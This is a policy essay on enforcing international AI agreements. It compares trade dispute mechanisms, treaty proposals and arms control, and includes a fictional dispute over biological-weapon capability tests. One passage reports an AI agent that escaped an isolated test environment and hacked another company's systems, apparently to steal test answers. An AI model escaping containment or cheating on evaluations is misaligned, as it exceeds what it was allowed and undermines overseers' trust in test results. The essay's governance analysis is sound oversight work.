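On paper, the AI Office has more suitable powers. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's documents and, if those are not enough, test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the source code and fine a developer that refuses. But it does not have to issue a ruling when a researcher or foreign government writes to it.

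American attorneys general can act under consumer-protection laws that were not written for AI. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued both OpenAI and Altman (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to Altman about a July test of how well an agent running on two of OpenAI's most advanced models could hack. The agent escaped from a test environment that should have been isolated and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI learned that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

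The letter told OpenAI to preserve records in eleven categories, including its rules for safe testing and any complaints about missing safeguards. An AI inspector could use that list with few changes. The letter also demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers and asked it to stop this type of hacking test until it could show that it had the risk under control. Stopping such tests for long would leave everyone less informed about the danger, so a regulator should usually set conditions for containing a test and let it resume once the developer meets them.

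The attorneys general could threaten to sue, but SB 53, California's law for AI developers, was little help. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the incident fell outside its disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it.

American federalism would also hinder a foreign government's petition, because Washington cannot order California's attorney general to open a case. The labour mechanism avoided this problem because Mexico had a national labour ministry and new national laws to enforce. Congress also authorised $180 million over four years to help Mexico carry out its reforms. For AI, the United States would probably need a federal office with its own inspectors.

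### Stopping one model

Border controls make the labour mechanism work because they let the United States penalise a factory without sending anyone inside. The factory's exports to the United States have to pass American customs officers, who can identify the goods and charge more duty or turn them back.

The nearest equivalent for AI is restricting a model that customers use over the internet. This can work quickly, as in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two models on American orders. The developer's own government has the most control, because it can order the company to stop the service everywhere. Other governments can only block it at home, and determined users may bypass the block.

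A penalty on one model is also easy to evade if its developer can make small changes and sell it under a new name. The restriction should therefore cover every model built from the same weights until the developer has repaired the breach. The labour mechanism's rising penalties for repeat offenders would also help, provided that every confirmed breach counted towards them, including any the company repaired during the first review.

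None of this helps once people have downloaded the weights, because they can run the copies without the developer's help. A developer cannot recall a model that thousands of strangers hold in the way that a factory can rehire a worker it dismissed unfairly.

A petition about a downloadable model would have to come before its release. Developers could give notice of the release date and file a list of the required tests they had completed, perhaps 30 days in advance. Employees and outside researchers could then petition about a missing test while the weights were still private, and the regulator could postpone the release for a short, fixed period. Delay would hurt honest developers, so a petitioner should have to identify the missing test and give some evidence that the developer had not run it.

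Models that never leave the company are a separate problem because there is no product to hold at a border or remove from a market. One of the models in OpenAI's July incident was unreleased, and Anthropic's August report described an internal model that the company had no plans to sell. Regulators would have to restrict how a company used such a model inside its own systems, which requires inspectors with continuing access.

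Politics may be a greater obstacle. Mexico accepted a lopsided mechanism as part of a trade agreement with its largest customer. In an AI agreement, the United States would be the main target of complaints, and no other country has as much leverage over it as it had over Mexico. The American Economic Liberties Project proposes separating the labour mechanism's fact-finding from the rest and applying it equally to all three USMCA countries. A similar arrangement might be the most that the United States and China would accept for AI at first. An inspection with a published finding but no automatic penalty would still have given the Midas Project an answer.

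## Proposed AI agreements and an example dispute

Researchers have proposed several international agreements on AI, some with complete treaty articles. The proposals mostly detail what to prohibit and how to detect violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into rules, technical means of verifying compliance, and an institution that enforces the rules and resolves disputes, but it analyses only the technical means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has a similar scope. Verification deserves attention because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues, states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. But verification only produces evidence, and someone must still decide what it proves.

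### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. Each government would regulate its own developers under common minimum standards, for example by licensing any training run above 10^24 computing operations. The organisation's auditors would check whether the government had put the standards into law and could enforce them. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly.

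A country that failed an audit would lose trade. Members would ban imports of goods produced at any stage using AI from an uncertified country, and they could refuse to sell that country advanced chips. In a stricter version, a member would have to adopt these bans to keep its own certificate. That would help a country like Antigua, whose own retaliation hardly hurt the United States, because every member would apply the penalty without anyone organising it.

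Trager and colleagues borrow the idea from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators, and the United States can ban airlines from countries that fall short. Worldwide accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of this improvement. The share of countries complying with the money-laundering standards rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but the standards' effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

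The proposal does not set out how a country could contest the loss of its certificate. This is a serious gap, because a mistake about one regulator could shut a country's AI products out of most markets. Under Article 84 of the aviation treaty, by contrast, the organisation's council decides disputes between members, the disputing states do not vote, and the loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice. In 2020 the court ruled on such appeals after four Arab states closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft.

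A country without a certificate could also challenge the import bans at the WTO. Trager and colleagues think the bans are, at first sight, compatible with trade law, though the later security rulings make that less certain. They suggest a small group of states could start the organisation and admit others over time. After the tuna ruling, that group's standards would probably not count as international, so the bans would lose one of their best defences.

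### Safety institutes as judges

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would decide whether developers may continue training their most powerful models. The institutes would set a compute threshold and test each model above it at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Private auditors could check the developer's security and management. A developer might also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the model's risks stay below a set level. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, member governments would have to make sure development paused.

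The developer would bear the burden of proof, because the institutes must be "convinced" that the risk is acceptable. An accuser would not have to prove that a model is dangerous, which would be difficult. But an institute may get the necessary access and security clearance only for models made in its own country. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect the institutes to accept each other's results, so the American institute would usually judge American companies on everyone's behalf.

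The proposed treaty does not specify what would happen if two institutes tested the same model and disagreed. It also has no appeal process for a developer that thinks a pause is unjustified, and no penalty for a government that ignores its institute. An international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but the treaty does not give it the power to settle their disagreements.

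### A council led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

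Their Article XI has the fastest dispute procedure of any of these proposals. A state that suspects a violation notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. They based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. If the explanation is not good enough, the complainant can go to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China.

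The council could use intelligence reports, information from whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites. If it found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Article XI provides no appeal.

A more basic weakness of the inspection rule is that the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. WTO members similarly reversed their voting rule so that losing governments could no longer block rulings.

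States could also take Protective Actions before the council reviewed them. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. If a misread test could lead to an air strike, the case for a neutral check on the facts is much stronger than in a trade dispute over tuna.

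### A proposal that cites the WTO

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is the most explicit about copying trade law. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who also worked on the certification proposal, led the programme behind it. Many of the contributors work for Chinese companies and research institutes.

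The framework calls for binding mediation and arbitration and cites the WTO's dispute system as experience to draw on. Governments, companies, researchers and members of the public could all use the procedure, but only governments can bring a WTO case. Support for binding arbitration from so many Chinese institutions is encouraging, though it does not commit the Chinese government.

The plan leaves most of the difficult questions open, including who would appoint the arbitrators, what evidence they could demand and whether the loser could appeal. It proposes regular public assessments that would affect the international reputation of states that break the rules, but the gambling case gives little reason to think such assessments would make a powerful government comply. The framework also praises the WTO for resolving disputes through binding rulings, although by 2025 losing governments had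 been able to block such rulings for nearly six years.

### AI clauses in trade agreements

In *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, Kushe and Mugdha (2025) argue that governments should develop AI rules through trade agreements because a global treaty is unlikely. Trade agreements already have panels and penalties, so negotiators would not have to create a new court.

So far those panels have little to enforce. Kushe and Mugdha report that 18 trade agreements contain some provision on AI, mostly promises to cooperate or to "endeavour" to do something. A government that promises to endeavour can try and fail without breaking its promise. A 2020 agreement between Australia and Singapore was the first with a separate article on AI.

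Some agreements also keep digital disputes away from their panels. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which covers China, Japan and 13 other Asia-Pacific countries, excludes its whole chapter on electronic commerce from dispute settlement. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore excludes firm commitments, including those on data transfers and the location of servers. Governments can still bring disputes over its article on AI, but that article only requires them to endeavour to promote ethical frameworks.

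A firm promise could even hinder safety testing. Several trade agreements forbid governments from demanding a product's source code as a condition of sale. The USMCA lets regulators ask for it in a specific investigation, but a clause without that exception might help a developer resist inspection. Kushe and Mugdha want future agreements to protect governments' access to audit logs and some security information. They also propose deadlines for making "endeavour" clauses binding, and a standing committee that could interpret the AI provisions and conduct joint audits.

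| Proposal | Who finds a breach | Evidence | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | International certifying body | Audits of national laws and regulators | Import bans, possibly no chips | Not described |
| Scholefield and colleagues | National safety institutes | Model tests, audits and safety cases | Pause in development | Not described |
| Scher and colleagues | Council led by the US and China | Inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers | Monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or force | Not described |
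| World Internet Conference | Arbitrators | Not described | Damage to reputation | Not described |
| Existing trade agreements | Trade panel, unless the clause is excluded | Mainly the governments' submissions | Loss of trade benefits | Usually none |

### The case for inspectors without judges

The lack of appeals may be realistic. Most arms-control treaties have no court, even though they cover the most dangerous weapons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI. START required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. It had detailed rules for verification, and the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in its first few years. They discussed complaints in a joint commission, and either could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened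 its supreme interests.

On this view, the United States and China might admit each other's inspectors but never accept a court, as American treatment of the Appellate Body suggests. If negotiators insisted on a court, they could lose the inspections too.

A later dispute over the same weapons shows the problem with having no judge. In early 2023 the United States accused Russia of breaking New START, a successor to the 1991 treaty, by refusing inspections. Weeks later Russia suspended its participation and accused the United States of non-compliance. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right. Given the war in Ukraine, a ruling might not have kept Russia in the treaty, but it would have given other countries something better to rely on than two opposing statements.

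AI also needs a neutral judge of facts more than nuclear arms control did, because two competent teams can test the same AI model and get very different scores, while inspectors counting the missiles at a base should get the same number. Trager and colleagues add that arms control is slow and often fails, and that referring violations to the UN Security Council is highly politicised. They prefer to start with civilian AI, where most advanced development takes place and existing forms of international regulation seem easier to apply.

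A sensible compromise would let independent experts make a binding finding about what a model did in a test and whether the test met the agreement's requirements. A political council would then decide on any penalty against a state. The United States and China could each veto penalties, but not the experts' finding, which other governments could use to justify keeping the model off their own markets. This would work much less well for military models or models that developers use only internally.

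### An invented dispute over 50 test tasks

The following dispute is fictional, including the states, the agreement and the test results. Two states belong to an agreement that limits how much AI models can help with biological weapons. Before a developer releases a model, its government must certify that the model can complete no more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. An international secretariat keeps 400 such tasks secret, and each institute receives a random 50 of them.

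State A's institute tests a new model on 50 tasks, and the model completes 6 of them (12%). State A certifies the model and notifies the other members 30 days before the planned release. The notification gives State B's institute access to the model, which completes 16 of that institute's own 50 tasks (32%).

Before the two governments argue about honesty or competence, they should ask whether luck could explain the gap. Together the institutes recorded 22 successes in 100 attempts. If the model's true success rate were 22% in both tests, the standard error of the difference between them would be:

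√(0.22 × 0.78 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.083, or 8.3 percentage points

The actual difference is 20 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in roughly 1.6% of such comparisons, or about 3% by a more exact calculation for small samples. The institutes therefore probably tested the model in different ways, though chance could still explain the gap.

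A single difference in test method could explain the gap between the two results. Suppose State A gave the model one attempt at each task, while State B gave it three and counted the task as completed if any succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, the chance of completing a task in three attempts would be 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%. Both institutes could have measured the same model correctly. In real tests, some tasks are harder than others, so extra attempts usually help less than this, but differences in tools or prompt wording could account for the rest of the gap.

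Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits partly because they prevent disputes over vague terms. Such limits work fairly well for computing operations, which a developer can count. A limit on what a model can do also needs an agreed way to measure that ability, but the agreement only requires testing "under realistic conditions".

### From concern to remedy

State B files a concern two weeks before the planned release. It attaches its results, the settings it used and the calculation above. Other members can support either side. State A has five days to reply, which is the deadline in the draft by Scher and colleagues. It sends its own test records. The two institutes then consult for a week. They discover the difference in the number of attempts but cannot agree on which method the agreement requires.

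The secretariat now draws three experts from a standing list of people without ties to the developer or either institute, and they run a joint retest. They use all 400 tasks because 50 would give an imprecise result. For a model with a true completion rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way with 50 tasks and about 4 with 400. The experts try both methods on the same version of the model, with the same tools. The model completes 52 tasks (13%) with one attempt at each and 116 (29%) with three.

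In the retest, the model meets the limit under one method and exceeds it under the other, so a panel has to decide what "realistic conditions" means. It rules for State B because a person trying to make a weapon could easily repeat a question. State A must withdraw its certificate until the model passes with three attempts. The panel finds no bad faith and imposes no fine.

State A appeals, arguing that members never agreed to three attempts and that the panel has invented a rule. The United States made a similar complaint about the Appellate Body. The argument is reasonable. The appeal judges uphold the result because a single attempt was clearly unrealistic for this kind of misuse, but they refuse to require three attempts in every future test. They leave that number to the members, who can add it to the agreement's technical annex.

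Meanwhile, the developer trains a filter to block the dangerous requests. The experts test the model again with three attempts per task, and it completes 44 of the 400, or 11%. State A issues a new certificate. If the developer had refused to make changes, every member would have kept the model off its market.

If the annex had specified one attempt, State B would have lost, even though it had found a real danger, and could only have asked members to change the test. Negotiators should therefore settle the number of attempts, the permitted tools and the treatment of refusals before they argue about whether the limit should be 20% or 15%.

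### Shortening the timetable

The WTO's nominal time limits for a dispute add up to 29 months without a compliance panel. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and began a limited release of GPT-5.6 in late June, less than five months later. At that pace, a developer would release five or six more models before the deadline for correcting the first.

| Step | WTO time limit | Invented AI agreement |
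|---|---|---|
| Reply and consultations | 2 months | 12 days |
| First ruling | 9 months | 28 days, including a three-week retest |
| Appeal | 3 months | 45 days |
| Compliance | Up to 15 months | 30 days, during the appeal |
| Total | 29 months | 85 days |

The most time can be saved at the compliance stage. A government may need more than a year to change a law, but a developer can often change a model's safeguards much faster, as Anthropic did in less than three weeks in June 2026. The panel can also work faster because it answers one narrow question and the retest replaces months of written argument about the facts. The experts must be listed before the dispute begins, since choosing them during the case could take longer than the test.

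Some evidence would still take months to gather. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's idea of a randomised trial to test whether non-experts could create biological weapons with a model's help. A panel might learn much more about the real danger from such a trial than from a set of tasks. If the panel needed a trial, it would have to rule provisionally on the tests it had and review the decision when the trial ended.

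An interim restriction should apply from the day State B files its concern. The developer could give the model to vetted customers, with a filter on biological questions, but could not offer it to the public or publish its weights. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body make urgent changes to the limits for 30 days without the council's approval. In this dispute, the restriction would need to last 40 days, until the first ruling. If State B lost, the developer would release its model 26 days late. If State B won, the restriction would continue until the model passed, about eight weeks after the planned release.

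That is a substantial burden when models stay at the frontier for only a few months, and rivals would be tempted to impose it on each other. One score above the limit should not be enough to restrict a release. Even if a model's true success rate were 12%, a test of 50 tasks would produce a score above the 20% limit about 3% of the time. If ten institutes each ran such a test, there would be about a 28% chance that at least one score exceeded the limit by luck. The agreement could require either a score so far above the limit that chance is unlikely to explain it, after allowing for the number of institutes that ran the test, or confirmation by a second institute.
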